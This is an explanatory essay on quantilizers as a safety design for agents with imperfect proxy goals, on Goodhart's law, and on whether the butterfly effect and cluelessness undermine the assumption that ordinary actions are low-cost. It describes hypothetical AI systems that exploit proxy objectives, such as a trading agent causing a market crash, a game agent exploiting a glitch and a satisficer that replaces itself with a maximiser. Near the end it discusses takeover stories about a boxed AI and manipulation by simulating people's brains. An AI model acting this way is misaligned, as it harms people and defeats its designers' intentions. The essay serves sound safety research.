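# Large unpredictable effects of ordinary actions, and how quantilizers trade expected benefit for bounded cost

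## Maximisers, proxy goals and unknown costs

A quantilizer is a proposed design for an artificial agent. Decision theorists usually model an agent as taking the one action it rates highest, but a quantilizer picks at random from the top-rated portion of a set of ordinary actions, such as those a person in the same job might take. Jessica Taylor proposed the design in 2015, when she was a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation that studies the safety of advanced AI. She meant it for agents whose designers have not managed to write down everything they care about, which is probably true of any agent with a task in the real world. The *Quantilization* entry on LessWrong, a discussion forum where much of this work first appeared, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. The argument for its safety depends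 heavily on the premise that ordinary actions do little harm on average.

### Expected utility

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome of an action, with higher numbers for better outcomes. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability that the action leads to that outcome. In symbols, EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o), where the sum runs over the possible outcomes o. *On expected utility, part 1*, an essay by Joe Carlsmith, describes a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000. If utility is the number of lives saved, the certain rescue has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble has 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Maximising expected utility therefore means taking the gamble, although it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. A single rare outcome can account for all of an action's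 expected utility if it is large enough, whether it is a benefit or a harm.

A maximiser is an agent that takes the action with the highest expected utility by its own utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility theory the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality (roughly, how to choose means to given ends). It also lists four challenges to the theory: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities and aversion to risk. Artificial maximisers would be a concern even if the theory met all four challenges, because an agent may follow it exactly with the wrong utility function.

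### Proxy utility and true utility

MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of Taylor's paper on quantilizers, describes her example of an agent given the task of making money on the stock market. The agent is a maximiser that disregards whether it accidentally causes a market crash. Its designers included the money they want in its utility function. They also care that the market keeps working and that other people keep their savings, but they left these out, perhaps because they never had to explain them to human brokers.

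The designers give the agent a proxy utility function, U, but they care about the true utility, V, which nobody has written down in full. Suppose that ordinary trading plans earn the firm up to £2 million and hurt nobody, while one peculiar sequence of orders earns £50 million by setting off a crash that destroys £1 billion of other people's savings. If U is the firm's profit in millions of pounds, the peculiar sequence has a proxy utility of 50 and the best ordinary plan has 2. If the designers give strangers' losses the same weight as the firm's gains, the true utility of the sequence is 50 − 1,000 = −950. A maximiser will still choose it, without malice or miscalculation, because it earns the firm the most.

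The same problem arises outside finance. In an example from MIRI's summary, an agent with the goal of curing cancer might lower cancer rates by raising the rate of some other terminal illness. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, imagine a team that wants a plan for finding a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team would be happy with a plan to rent computers and search broadly through possible remedies, but unhappy with a plan to build many robotic laboratories that run experiments very fast and do large damage to the biosphere. According to Taylor and colleagues, naive attempts to formalise an instruction such as "without doing anything drastic" usually produce functions that turn out on inspection to reward behaviour nobody intended.

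### Why a harder search makes matters worse

There is a fairly general reason to expect a more capable agent to stray further from what its designers had in mind. Taylor and colleagues quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell's observation that a system optimising a function of n variables, when the objective depends on only k of them, will often set the remaining variables to extreme values. The objective doesn't penalise changes to a variable it leaves out. If moving that variable allows even a slightly higher score, a thorough search will move it, and will keep moving it as long as the score keeps rising. In the stock-market case, the objective includes profit but not the stability of the market, so the agent can sacrifice stability for more profit.

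How far a maximiser departs from its designers' intentions depends on how well it searches. A weak trading program would never find the sequence of orders that brings down the market, and after years of good behaviour its designers might conclude that they had specified its goal well. Taylor and colleagues describe the same problem in video games. A learning system rewarded for its score may find a glitch that yields enormous scores, after which it will exploit the glitch and ignore the parts of the game that its programmers care about. A better learner is more likely to find the glitch. The same skill finds both solutions and loopholes that the programmers would never have thought of, and the proxy does not distinguish between them.

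The general form of this is Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Test scores are a reasonable guide to good teaching until teachers' pay depends on them. Then some teachers start teaching to the test, which raises scores but lowers the quality of what pupils learn. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Vanessa Kosoy, 2018), a mathematical treatment of quantilizers that choose step by step, addresses the "extremal" version of the law, in which aggressive optimisation of a proxy takes the agent outside the region where the proxy was accurate. In *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove that the law's severity depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between measure and goal, meaning how often very large discrepancies occur. Where the tail is long, pushing up the measure can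 damage the goal. Intuitively, a candidate at the top of a very long list is there either because it is good or because the measure overrates it, and when gross overrating is rare but not vanishingly rare, overrated candidates fill the top of the list. A market crash that shows up in the accounts as profit is an example of such overrating.

### Mild optimisation

Designers who expect their proxy to be wrong somewhere can try to write a better one or to build an agent that behaves tolerably with a flawed one. Mild optimisation is an example of the second approach. It includes any design that pursues a goal without searching for the most extreme way to achieve it. *Mild optimization*, an entry on the reference site Arbital, gives the example of painting one car pink, where a mild optimiser paints the car and stops.

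Capping a maximiser's utility does not limit its effort. Suppose its utility is 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so that a second pink car adds nothing. The agent can never be quite certain that it has succeeded, and a plan with a 0.9999 probability of producing a pink car still ranks above one with 0.999 (Arbital). It can always raise the probability a little further by using more paint, painting more cars or adding more sensors to check the paint.

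There are several obvious remedies, but most are flawed. Satisficing, an idea from the economist Herbert Simon, means accepting any option that clears a set threshold, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has suggested it for AI. Taylor and colleagues give a case in which it fails, and Bostrom acknowledges the flaw. If a clever system is told to make at least 1,234,567 paperclips with a 99.9% probability of success, the first plan it considers may be to make as many paperclips as is physically possible, which clears the threshold. Arbital adds that a plan in which the satisficer replaces itself with a maximiser may clear it too.

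Another approach is to penalise side effects, but these are hard to distinguish from the effects the task is meant to have. Taylor and colleagues describe a system that must build a house while changing the world as little as possible. It could improve its score by building the house and then keeping the owner out. Such an agent may also still be a maximiser with respect to the penalty. If it drives its measured impact as close to zero as it can, any small error in the impact measure is subject to the same optimisation pressure as an error in the goal. Arbital therefore treats low impact and mildness as complementary and recommends both.

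Another option is to limit the search. Makers of computer games do this when they restrict how many moves ahead a chess program looks, so that people can enjoy playing against it. In 2016 Taylor and colleagues thought that many AI systems of the time were mild only because they lacked the resources to optimise harder, and they expected this to become harder to rely on as systems improved. Limiting the search reduces the danger, but it also makes the system less capable.

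Taylor proposed quantilization, in which an agent draws at random from the best fraction q of a set of ordinary actions. Its expected unknown cost is then at most 1/q times that of drawing from the whole set. The bound is therefore reassuring only if ordinary actions have a low expected cost.

### Ordinary actions as the measure of cost

People often pursue imperfectly stated goals, usually without causing disasters such as market crashes. Quantilization turns this observation into an assumption. It needs a base distribution, which is a probability distribution over actions that the designers regard as ordinary. MIRI's example is a set of actions weighted by how likely a human is to perform each one. Quantilization also needs a definition of cost, which is the harm an action does to true utility that the proxy does not count. In Taylor's original definition, cost is never negative, so an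 action that does some uncounted good has a cost of zero, and that good does not offset harm done elsewhere.

If a human broker in the invented trading example would hit on the disastrous sequence of orders once in 100,000 plans, the expected cost of drawing a plan from the base distribution is £1 billion ÷ 100,000, or £10,000, which is small beside the profit on a typical plan. The expected cost of the maximiser's choice is the full £1 billion. The idea is attractive because the designers don't need to know which sequence is dangerous, or even that one exists, as long as they are right that ordinary behaviour rarely includes such a sequence.

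*When to use quantilization* (Ryan Carey, 2019) offers the intuition that somebody who writes a reward function may forget some possible failures, but should not leave out mistakes they often make themselves. This seems plausible for harms that appear soon and nearby. If a broker caused a small panic every week, the broker would hear about it, and whoever wrote the next agent's instructions would think to mention panics. It is much less plausible for harms that arrive decades later by a route nobody can trace. People could be causing such harms every day without anybody knowing to list them as things to avoid.

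How well quantilization works depends on the pool it draws from. In a discussion of the teachers and their test scores beneath Carey's post, one participant describes quantilization as picking a teacher at random from those above some performance threshold, and says it works best when the pool contains a fixed, finite amount of counterfeit performance. If every teacher games the test as far as possible, there may be no limit to the counterfeit performance, and drawing at random gives little protection. Taylor and colleagues likewise regard the choice of base distribution as the main problem with quantilizers. A random action from the distribution has to be safe, and an action from its top 1% has to be likely to achieve the goal.

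### When ordinary actions may not be cheap

The harms discussed so far are ones that ordinary people hardly ever cause. But an ordinary action may also have a large downstream effect, good or bad, which is a part of its true value that comes through long causal chains. Someone who leaves home a minute late slightly alters the movements of everyone they meet. If the world amplifies such small differences (the butterfly effect), the delay may change who is born, or who is on the road when an accident happens.

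This raises the question of whether everyday actions already have large downstream effects that a capable agent could foresee. If they do, can a scheme still be safe if it relies on ordinary actions doing little harm?

Taylor posed the second question in a post that the LessWrong entry dates to 28 September 2015. She worried that the good and bad effects of ordinary actions might roughly cancel, while a quantilizer would keep most of the bad effects and lose the good ones. According to MIRI's summary of her paper, quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where the agent has to make many choices in a row, and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Carey says that, for a fully general and autonomous task, one should model the uncounted part of an action's value as unlimited in both directions. He leaves open whether Taylor's more favourable assumption,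 that the uncounted part can only be harm, fits any task that matters.

Taylor and colleagues regard any solution as unsatisfactory in the long term if it depends critically on the system's ignorance of a discoverable fact. By that standard, a solution can't rely on agents failing to tell good downstream effects from bad ones when the difference is discoverable. If no agent could ever discover whether leaving home late does good or harm in the long run, the expected downstream effect would be much the same for leaving late as for leaving on time, and it would not affect the choice between them. The seriousness of the problem therefore depends largely on whether such effects are large at all, and on whether they are impossible to predict or only difficult.

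## Whether ordinary actions have large effects

A driver who leaves home a minute late could affect the future in several senses. History may go differently than it would have if she had left on time. The delay may also change the probability of something good or bad, such as a war, and that change may or may not be large compared with what she meant to achieve by driving to work. Discussions of the butterfly effect often fail to distinguish these claims, but someone can believe that the future depends on the delay and still deny that the delay makes war any more likely.

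The difference in expected true utility between leaving late (a) and leaving on time (a′) is Σ [P(o | a) − P(o | a′)] · V(o). If both choices give every outcome the same probability, the sum is zero, even if they would lead to almost entirely different futures. A quantilizer's guarantee is a bound on expected cost, so the remote effects of ordinary actions threaten it only if they make these probabilities differ between actions.

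### Weather

In a 1972 lecture, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. In a chaotic system, two states that start out almost identical tend to diverge exponentially until they have little in common. According to the philosopher Brett Park's *Causation Beyond Manipulation*, the weather becomes chaotic on a timescale of about 14 days, and a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another) on a timescale of about 5 seconds.

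It is fairly well established that the atmosphere amplifies small differences. Park cites work that used atmospheric observations to estimate how fast similar weather states diverge. It is less clear how far any particular disturbance will spread. Lorenz's 1963 model had only three equations, and the full equations for a moving fluid are much harder to analyse. According to Park, errors at a scale of a few kilometres grow quickly, but how much they grow into differences at the scale of a continent varies a great deal.

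Park describes a calculation by the physicist Michael Berry about a system simpler than the weather, two oxygen atoms colliding in a closed container. The gravity of a single electron at the edge of the observable universe would noticeably change where the atoms collide by the 56th collision. If the weather is even roughly this sensitive, many ordinary actions could affect it as much as a butterfly could, including driving a car, which disturbs far more air.

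### A late car trip

Suppose the driver leaves at 8:01 instead of 8:00. At the end of her road she pulls out in front of a van, which loses four seconds. If the next traffic light is red, the van would have waited there anyway, and the delay disappears. If the light is about to turn red, the van misses it and loses a minute. Both are common, so some delays probably die out while others grow and spread to more drivers.

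Hilary Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), gives a similar example of pausing on the way home to help an old lady across the road. The pause slightly delays or advances many other people's journeys and affects who runs into whom. Some of these people were going to conceive a child that day. Greaves says that a delay of even a few seconds is overwhelmingly likely to change which sperm fertilises the egg, and so which child the couple has. She cites no biology for the claim about timing, but if a different sperm does fertilise the egg, the child will almost certainly be different. Derek Shiller, in *Chance and the dissipation of our acts' effects*, says that one couple can produce about 70 trillion chromosome combinations. Even with the same egg, the father's chromosomes allow about 8 million combinations.

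It is less obvious that the late driver affects any such couple on the same day. Shiller's figure of 130 million births a year comes to about 356,000 a day. In a world of seven billion people, this means that on a given day roughly one person in 10,000 conceives a child who is later born. If the late departure disturbs only 100 people, there is about a 1% chance that one of them is among these parents. If it disturbs 10,000 people, the expected number is about one. But the people it disturbs go on to delay others the next day, and if the car's wake eventually changes the weather, it will change the movements of almost everyone. Over months, the late departure seems very likely to change who is born, although nobody has traced such a chain of events.

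Once one child has replaced another, the effects are no longer trivial. The two children would have different friends, make different decisions and be involved in different accidents. Greaves points out that many of these differences will matter more than whether one old lady got help across the road, even if neither child is remarkable. In Shiller's account of the argument, a change to a few people in one generation also leads, on average, to at least twice as many changes in the next. A single replaced child would then lead to about a million replaced people after twenty generations.

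That still doesn't show that the broad course of history would change. Entirely different people could behave in much the same way and fight much the same wars. But the philosopher James Lenman, who started much of the modern debate with an article in 2000, thought that individuals make a large difference. In his example, a bandit called Richard raids a village in what is now southern Germany about a hundred years before the birth of Jesus. He kills everyone except Angie, a pregnant woman whom he spares on a whim. Angie turns out to be an ancestor of Adolf Hitler, so Richard's mercy leads to the deaths of Hitler's millions of victims. This ancestry is more plausible than it looks. Shiller notes that Hitler's family tree has about 2^100 places in Angie's generation, far more than the number of people then alive, so most people alive then who had any descendants in the 20th century were probably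 his ancestors.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009), a handout from an ethics course, lists among the possible replies to Lenman that perhaps somebody else would have done what Hitler did. *Does butterfly affect?*, a post on LessWrong, makes a similar argument about the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in 1914. It compares the assassination to a speck of dust that sets off freezing in water already cooled below its freezing point, where if one speck doesn't do it, another soon will. On this view, the tension between the great powers was the main cause of the First World War, and something else would soon have started the war if the assassination hadn't. A commenter replies that the chain of events from the assassination to the war looks quite direct, which is some evidence that the assassination mattered. Because nobody can rerun 1914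 to find out, the claim that small events change who exists is much better supported than the claim that they change which wars and governments a century has.

### Dependence without a change in probability

Another commenter on the LessWrong post suggests adding up a long list of whole numbers and checking whether the total is odd or even. Changing any one number from odd to even flips the answer. If you choose one number and a fair coin sets another, with 0 for heads and 1 for tails, the total is odd with probability one half whatever number you choose. Your choice therefore affects the outcome without changing its probability.

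Park argues that butterflies and tornadoes are related in the same way. He relies on a property of chaotic systems called mixing, which resembles how a drop of ink spreads evenly through a glass of water wherever it goes in. P(B at time t | A at time 0) approaches P(B) as t grows, where A and B are coarsely described events such as "the butterfly flaps" or "there is a tornado in Texas". The two probabilities are exactly equal only in the limit, but Park says they become indistinguishable in practice within a finite time.

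A butterfly can flap, or not flap, in countless precise ways. Suppose that everything else in the atmosphere stays exactly as it was. Some ways of flapping lead to a tornado a long time later and the rest do not, and the two kinds are very finely mixed. The same proportion of the ways of not flapping lead to the tornado. Flapping therefore leaves the probability of the tornado unchanged, but if the tornado does follow a flap, a slightly different flap could easily have prevented it. Park contrasts this with a man who sneezes in London just before the tornado touches down. The sneeze doesn't change the probability either, but only because the tornado was coming whether or not he sneezed, and no matter how he did it.

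Park also argues that, if a butterfly flapped and a tornado later occurred, the tornado very probably wouldn't have occurred without the flap. This is because removing the flap amounts to rolling the dice again, and tornadoes are rare. Suppose the probability of a tornado at a particular place and time is p = 1/10,000, whether or not the butterfly flaps. If there was a tornado, there is a 99.99% chance that a second roll would not have produced one. But the flap is just as likely to prevent a tornado that would otherwise have happened as to lead to one that would not. If we treat the two rolls as independent, each outcome has probability p(1 − p). Lorenz made the same point in 1972, when he said that a flap that could help to generate a tornado could equally well help to prevent one.

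The late car trip probably works similarly after enough time. If somebody dies in a road accident on the other side of the country two years later, that accident would almost certainly not have happened if the trip had started on time. But other accidents would have happened instead, with about the same expected number of deaths, so the one death doesn't show that leaving late is dangerous.

This extends Park's argument by analogy. He assumes a deterministic system that is at least approximately chaotic, and nobody has written down such equations for a society. Laws, institutions and habits can last for centuries, so a social event may change later probabilities when a gust of wind would not. Park's result is also about coarse descriptions. Given the exact details of one flap and the exact state of everything else, the probability of the tornado would be either 0 or 1. Park says that exploiting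 this would take god-like powers of control and prediction, and how close a capable agent could come is a separate question.

### Whether the effects fade

Greaves argues that the effects of an ordinary action don't fade with time. The number of people whose identity depends on the action will grow from one generation to the next, and each replacement of one possible person by another matters as much as the last. Greaves therefore rejects J. J. C. Smart's comparison of an action's effects to ripples on a pond. G. E. Moore had tentatively suggested a similar view in 1903, that the effects spread out until they amount to trifling changes over a wide area.

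She also rejects the idea that the good and bad effects will cancel out almost exactly. Suppose each effect is worth either +1 or −1, with equal probability and independently of the others. The total is then a random walk, and its typical distance from zero grows with the square root of the number of effects. The average distance is about 8 after 100 effects and about 80 after 10,000. Most of the 10,000 effects cancel, but the remainder is still larger than it was after 100. The expected total stays at zero because positive and negative totals are equally likely. If this is even roughly right, the actual effect of leaving late is very large, but its expected effect is close to whatever the driver could foresee.

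Shiller thinks that effects do fade, provided the world contains genuine chance, meaning events that the laws of nature leave open. In such a world, leaving late could lead to a huge number of possible futures, each with some probability, and an action has a lasting effect only if it changes those probabilities. Shiller measures the change by adding up the absolute differences between each outcome's probability with and without the action, then halving the total. On this measure, a coin that lands heads 60% of the time differs from a fair coin by 0.1.

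Shiller gives an example with two coins, one that lands heads 98% of the time and one that lands tails 98% of the time. You start tossing one of them and switch to the other whenever a toss lands against the current coin's bias. The first coin matters a great deal early on. On the tenth toss, the chance of heads is still 83% if you started with the heads coin and 17% if you started with the tails coin. These chances are about 56% and 44% by the fiftieth toss, and 51% and 49% by the hundredth. (Shiller puts the final difference at less than 0.01, although by his own measure it is about 0.017.) A bias that later events can reverse will eventually disappear, and Shiller believes that most everyday actions influence history only in this way.

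The rest of Shiller's argument treats the futures still possible after an action as if they were a random sample of all the futures that were possible before it. Large random samples from the same population resemble each other closely, and these samples would be very large. There are about 10^67 ways to order a deck of cards. He estimates that the total value of the future could take about 10^31 distinct levels, so if every order led to a different future, a single shuffle would allow about 10^36 futures for each level. The futures that follow from leaving late should then contain almost exactly the same mixture of good and bad as those that follow from leaving on time.

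The number of possible futures supports the argument less than Shiller suggests, because futures that branch off after the same event share that event and so aren't independent draws. If the late driver kills a cyclist, every future that follows will lack that cyclist. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that later events undo whatever bias the first event introduced. This is plausible for the outcome of a battle two thousand years ago, but less so for the extinction of a species, which nothing later reverses. Shiller accepts that some special actions have lasting effects and claims only that routine ones generally don't.

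The argument also needs real chance, and Shiller says it is unclear whether there is any. But Park assumes determinism and reaches a similar conclusion about probability, so the conclusion doesn't seem to depend on whether the world is deterministic. An everyday action should make very little difference to the probability of any broadly described event in the distant future.

When the stakes are high, even a very small change in probability can matter. A one-in-a-million change in the probability of a genocide that would kill six million people changes the expected number of deaths by six, which far outweighs the ordinary effects of most trips to work. A change of 10^-20, which Shiller gives as an example of a shift too small to count, would change the expected number by less than a trillionth of a death. Both arguments give reasons to expect a minute shift from actions with no systematic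 tendency to raise or lower the probability, but neither measures the actual shift.

### Cluelessness

Philosophers call the resulting uncertainty cluelessness. Lenman uses it to argue against consequentialism, the view that the right action is the one with the best consequences. As the MIT handout reconstructs his argument, the consequences we can foresee are only a tiny part of an action's actual consequences, so a consequentialist can hardly ever tell whether an action is right. This would apply even to Hitler's decision to start the Holocaust, which also changed who was later born. Lenman thinks this is absurd and concludes that consequentialism is false.

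Greaves agrees that we have no idea which of two actions will turn out better. She denies that this matters much in cases like the old lady's, because we can still compare expected consequences. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. Suppose two possible distant effects have values v₁ and v₂. If you give the same probability, p, to each way of matching them with your two options, they contribute p(v₁ − v₂) + p(v₂ − v₁) = 0 to the difference in expected value. Greaves calls this kind of case simple cluelessness.

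Lenman had already objected that this sort of reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, under which possibilities get equal probabilities when no evidence favours any of them. The principle contradicts itself if it is applied without restriction. If you know nothing about a book's colour, you could give red a probability of one half, because the book is either red or not, or a much smaller probability, because red is only one of many colours. Greaves replies that some restricted form of the principle must be right, even if nobody has managed to state it. Almost everyone would give heads a probability of one half for a coin they know nothing about, and she argues that the statistics of medical trials depend on similar assumptions. Her reply is convincing for the car trip, where the rival stories are symmetrical. It also has some support from physics in chaotic systems, where mixing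 is a positive reason to think that the probabilities are nearly equal.

Friederich (2025), in *Causation, Cluelessness, and the Long Term*, suggests that a case is simple as long as we have no reason to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would tend to be substantially better than those of the other. The consequences don't have to be exactly equal, since, as he points out, someone who helps the old lady is more likely to become her friend, meet her children and fall in love with her son.

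Greaves thinks other cases are troubling. In what she calls complex cluelessness, there are reasons to expect one action's indirect effects to be substantially better than another's and also reasons to expect them to be worse, and it is unclear how to weigh these reasons. Her main example is a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Saving a child's life adds one person to the population for perhaps sixty years. That person may have children, and lower child mortality also affects how many children other people choose to have. If the world is overpopulated, the harm from these changes could exceed the direct benefit, and if it is underpopulated, the benefit could be much larger than it first appears. The arguments on the two sides are about different things and aren't symmetric, so no principle of indifference can make them cancel.

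In such a case, Greaves suggests, a reasonable person may have to hold a set of probability functions instead of one. The donation could then have a positive expected value under some of these functions and a negative one under others, so it would have no single expected cost to put into a formula. Greaves also mentions going to war and raising taxes, as well as personal decisions such as choosing a degree course, having children and giving up caffeine. A base distribution of ordinary human actions would contain many decisions of this kind.

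Friederich thinks that whether donors can ignore a possible effect often depends on the kind of causation involved. Flipping a switch will turn on a lamp in almost any weather and whatever the mood of the people in the room. A bednet might save a child who later becomes a brutal military leader, but only through a long series of coincidences, and Friederich thinks donors can ignore that possibility. They shouldn't ignore effects that would occur under a wide range of conditions, but those are also the effects researchers can study. The charity evaluator GiveWell looked into whether bednets make mosquitoes resistant to insecticide, disrupt local markets, cause unequal treatment or draw skilled workers away from more urgent jobs. It concluded that none of these was likely to outweigh the benefits.

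Research will not settle every case. Friederich's example is work on solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. This work might reduce warming directly, but it might also weaken governments' resolve to cut emissions, and even a small trial could have that effect. Other philosophers doubt Greaves's distinction between the two kinds of cluelessness. The discussion note *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction fails and that the problem is worse than she believes. The dispute was still going in June 2026, when DiGiovanni's *Cluelessness* (2026) invited critiques of a related argument about consequences we are unaware of.

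Friederich also describes a case that doesn't involve chaos. Alice has to catch a boat and comes to a fork with no signpost. She has no reason to prefer either road, so both have the same expected value for her. But only one leads to the harbour, regardless of the weather or what anyone else does that day, and someone with a map would prefer that road. The distant effects of ordinary actions may likewise cancel in expectation for the people who perform them, but not for an agent that knows more than they do.

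## Whether a highly capable agent could predict or steer those effects

Alice could rely on a map because roads stay where they are, and a small error, such as a bend drawn slightly too sharp, wouldn't send her to the wrong place. An agent trying to predict the effects of leaving home a minute late would need far more accurate information. Its errors would grow over time, and how far ahead it could predict would depend largely on how fast they grew.

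### How fast errors grow

Let δ be the error in an agent's measurement of a system now, and let Δ be the largest error that still leaves a forecast useful. In a chaotic system a small error grows exponentially on average. After a time t it is about δe^(λt), where λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the rate of growth. Setting this equal to Δ and solving for t gives the prediction horizon, the time after which the forecast stops being useful:

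t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

The error doubles every (ln 2)/λ days. Suppose it doubles every three days, so that λ is about 0.23 per day. If the agent measures the system a million times more precisely, the error can double about 20 more times before it reaches Δ, because 2^20 is about a million. This extends the forecast by about 60 days. Another millionfold improvement adds only another 60, and seeing a full year further ahead would take measurements about 4 × 10^36 times better. An agent might reduce δ with better instruments or by drawing better inferences from the same readings, but neither would reduce the atmosphere's λ.

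The three-day figure comes from Lorenz's 1972 lecture. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains that it applies to errors in the position and intensity of cyclones. It now looks too long. According to Selz and Craig (2026), in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, errors of the size found in current forecasts double in about one day. At that rate, a millionfold improvement would extend forecasts by only 20 days.

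Even 20 days may be too many, because errors grow faster at smaller scales. Lorenz pointed out that errors in individual clouds double faster than errors in the weather system around them, and errors in the small eddies within a cloud double faster still. Palmer illustrates this with a weather model that divides the atmosphere into boxes and treats the air in each box as uniform. Suppose its forecasts are good for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes confines the errors to a smaller scale at first, but if errors grow twice as fast at that scale, the halving adds only 3.5 days. The next halving adds 1.75 days. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), which never exceeds 14 days however small the boxes become.

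Any constant ratio below one gives a ceiling, not just one half. If each halving added 90% as much time as the one before, the ceiling would be 70 days. Palmer calls this the real butterfly effect, to distinguish it from the milder chaos in Lorenz's three-equation model of 1963, where forecasters can see as far ahead as they like if they make the initial error small enough. In a system with the real butterfly effect, they can't see past the ceiling unless the initial error is exactly zero. Palmer wrote in 2024 that nobody knew whether the equations of fluid flow strictly imply such a limit, so most of the evidence for it comes from simulations.

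### Evidence from weather models

Selz and Craig looked for the limit in ICON, a conventional weather model that solves the physical equations. They started five forecasts from slightly different versions of the atmosphere on 26 June 2021 and timed how long they took to drift apart by a fixed amount. They repeated this with smaller initial differences, from the size of today's measurement errors down to 0.1% of that size. At first, shrinking the differences by the same factor always added the same amount of time. Once the differences were below about 10% of today's errors, the gains shrank, and the forecast horizon levelled off at 12 to 13 days. The exact number depends on how much drift counts as failure, a choice that Selz and Craig call arbitrary. They also didn't have the computing power to run this test on a grid finer than 20 km.

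AI weather models learn from decades of past weather instead of solving equations, and some have outperformed the best conventional models for up to 10 days ahead. They also tend not to show a limit on how far ahead the weather can be predicted. Selz and Craig (2023), in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, gave one of them, Pangu-Weather, the same tiny initial differences as ICON. After three days the energy of the differences had only about tripled, and was some 100,000 times smaller than in ICON. Selz and Craig concluded that Pangu-Weather had failed to learn how small errors grow, so its results don't show that forecasters could predict the weather as far ahead as they like by improving their measurements.

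Newer models have much the same problem. Selz and Craig tested five of them, and one behaved like Pangu-Weather. The other four showed at least some sign of a limit, of 15 to 17 days in the clearest cases, but this came from numerical noise in the computation. In two of them, the noise vanished when Selz and Craig used an ordinary processor instead of a graphics chip. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examined four models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread from small scales to larger ones, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth poorly. All of these tests used the same starting date, which Selz and Craig picked for its strong storms over North America, so they are less independent than the number of models suggests.

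Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, offer an explanation that also accounts for why these models forecast so well: their training data leave out small, fast processes. Pangu-Weather has separate versions that move forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version makes useful forecasts for 9.3 days and its errors grow slowly, while the 1-hour version makes useful forecasts for only 2.0 days and its errors grow in a way that resembles the butterfly effect. The paper reports the same pattern in a toy atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. Networks trained on all the variables at short intervals behaved much like the toy atmosphere, but they forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than networks trained only on the slow variables at long intervals.

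Hassanzadeh and colleagues also trained a model to run the weather backwards, and it reconstructed past weather with some skill for 6.5 days. This should be practically impossible in the real atmosphere, where friction and mixing destroy the information needed. The model seems to have learned a smoother system than the real atmosphere, so the slow growth of its errors is poor evidence that real errors grow slowly. The result is still encouraging for forecasters, because an agent may predict the broad course of events better by learning the average influence of small details than by trying to follow each one.

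The strongest evidence for a longer horizon comes from Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*. For each of 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions in hindsight until the forecast from GraphCast, another AI model, matched the later weather as closely as possible. The error after ten days fell by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of the starting times, they fitted the forecast to a longer period of 32 days. These forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days and showed some detectable skill until day 33. Vonich and Hakim infer that large-scale weather is predictable for at least this long, and suggest that small-scale errors may have only a weak influence on it.

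One objection is that Vonich and Hakim adjusted the starting conditions with hindsight. Pure memorisation is unlikely, since they could adjust only about 1.6% as many values as they had to match. But the adjustments may have compensated for faults in GraphCast instead of correcting errors in the starting conditions. The same starting conditions reduced Pangu-Weather's error at day four by only 21%, compared with 62% for GraphCast. In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting conditions alone and adjusted GraphCast itself, which improved the forecasts by a similar amount. They then allowed changes to the starting conditions only when these helped both models, and the gap between the two models' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. Some of the adjustment therefore seems to have corrected real errors in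 the starting conditions, though it is hard to say how much.

Nobody knows how to find such starting conditions before the weather happens. Whether the limit is two weeks or a month also matters less for predicting the distant effects of a car trip than for forecasting weather, because the late departure will affect who is born over many generations. Errors in Vonich and Hakim's adjusted forecasts doubled every 5.8 days. Even at that slow rate, errors would double about 63 times in a year, so forecasting a year further ahead would take measurements roughly 10^19 times better.

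### Whether chaos limits any intelligence

In *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, extends this argument beyond the weather. It begins with a kind of story told about very capable systems. An AI confined to a box says something to its keeper, who then speaks to the next person in a slightly different tone of voice, and the chain of events ends with factories that kill everyone. AI Impacts argues that no intelligence could plan this, because something in the chain will interact with a chaotic process and the planner will lose track of the chain.

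It compares three games. Almost anyone can learn to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so a cleverer player gains nothing. Chess rewards greater ability, and the best machines have beaten the best people since 1997. In pinball, nobody can plan the next shot if the ball bounces more than a few times before it returns to the flippers. A machine could still play better than a person without predicting the ball's path any further ahead, by reacting faster or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

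The human brain is a more contentious case. According to AI Impacts, chaos in neurons typically has a Lyapunov time (1/λ, the time in which an error grows about 2.7 times) of less than a second. It concludes that even the most accurate physically possible copy of a brain would stop matching the original within about a second. This would make it hard for an AI to manipulate somebody by testing thousands of remarks on a simulation of them.

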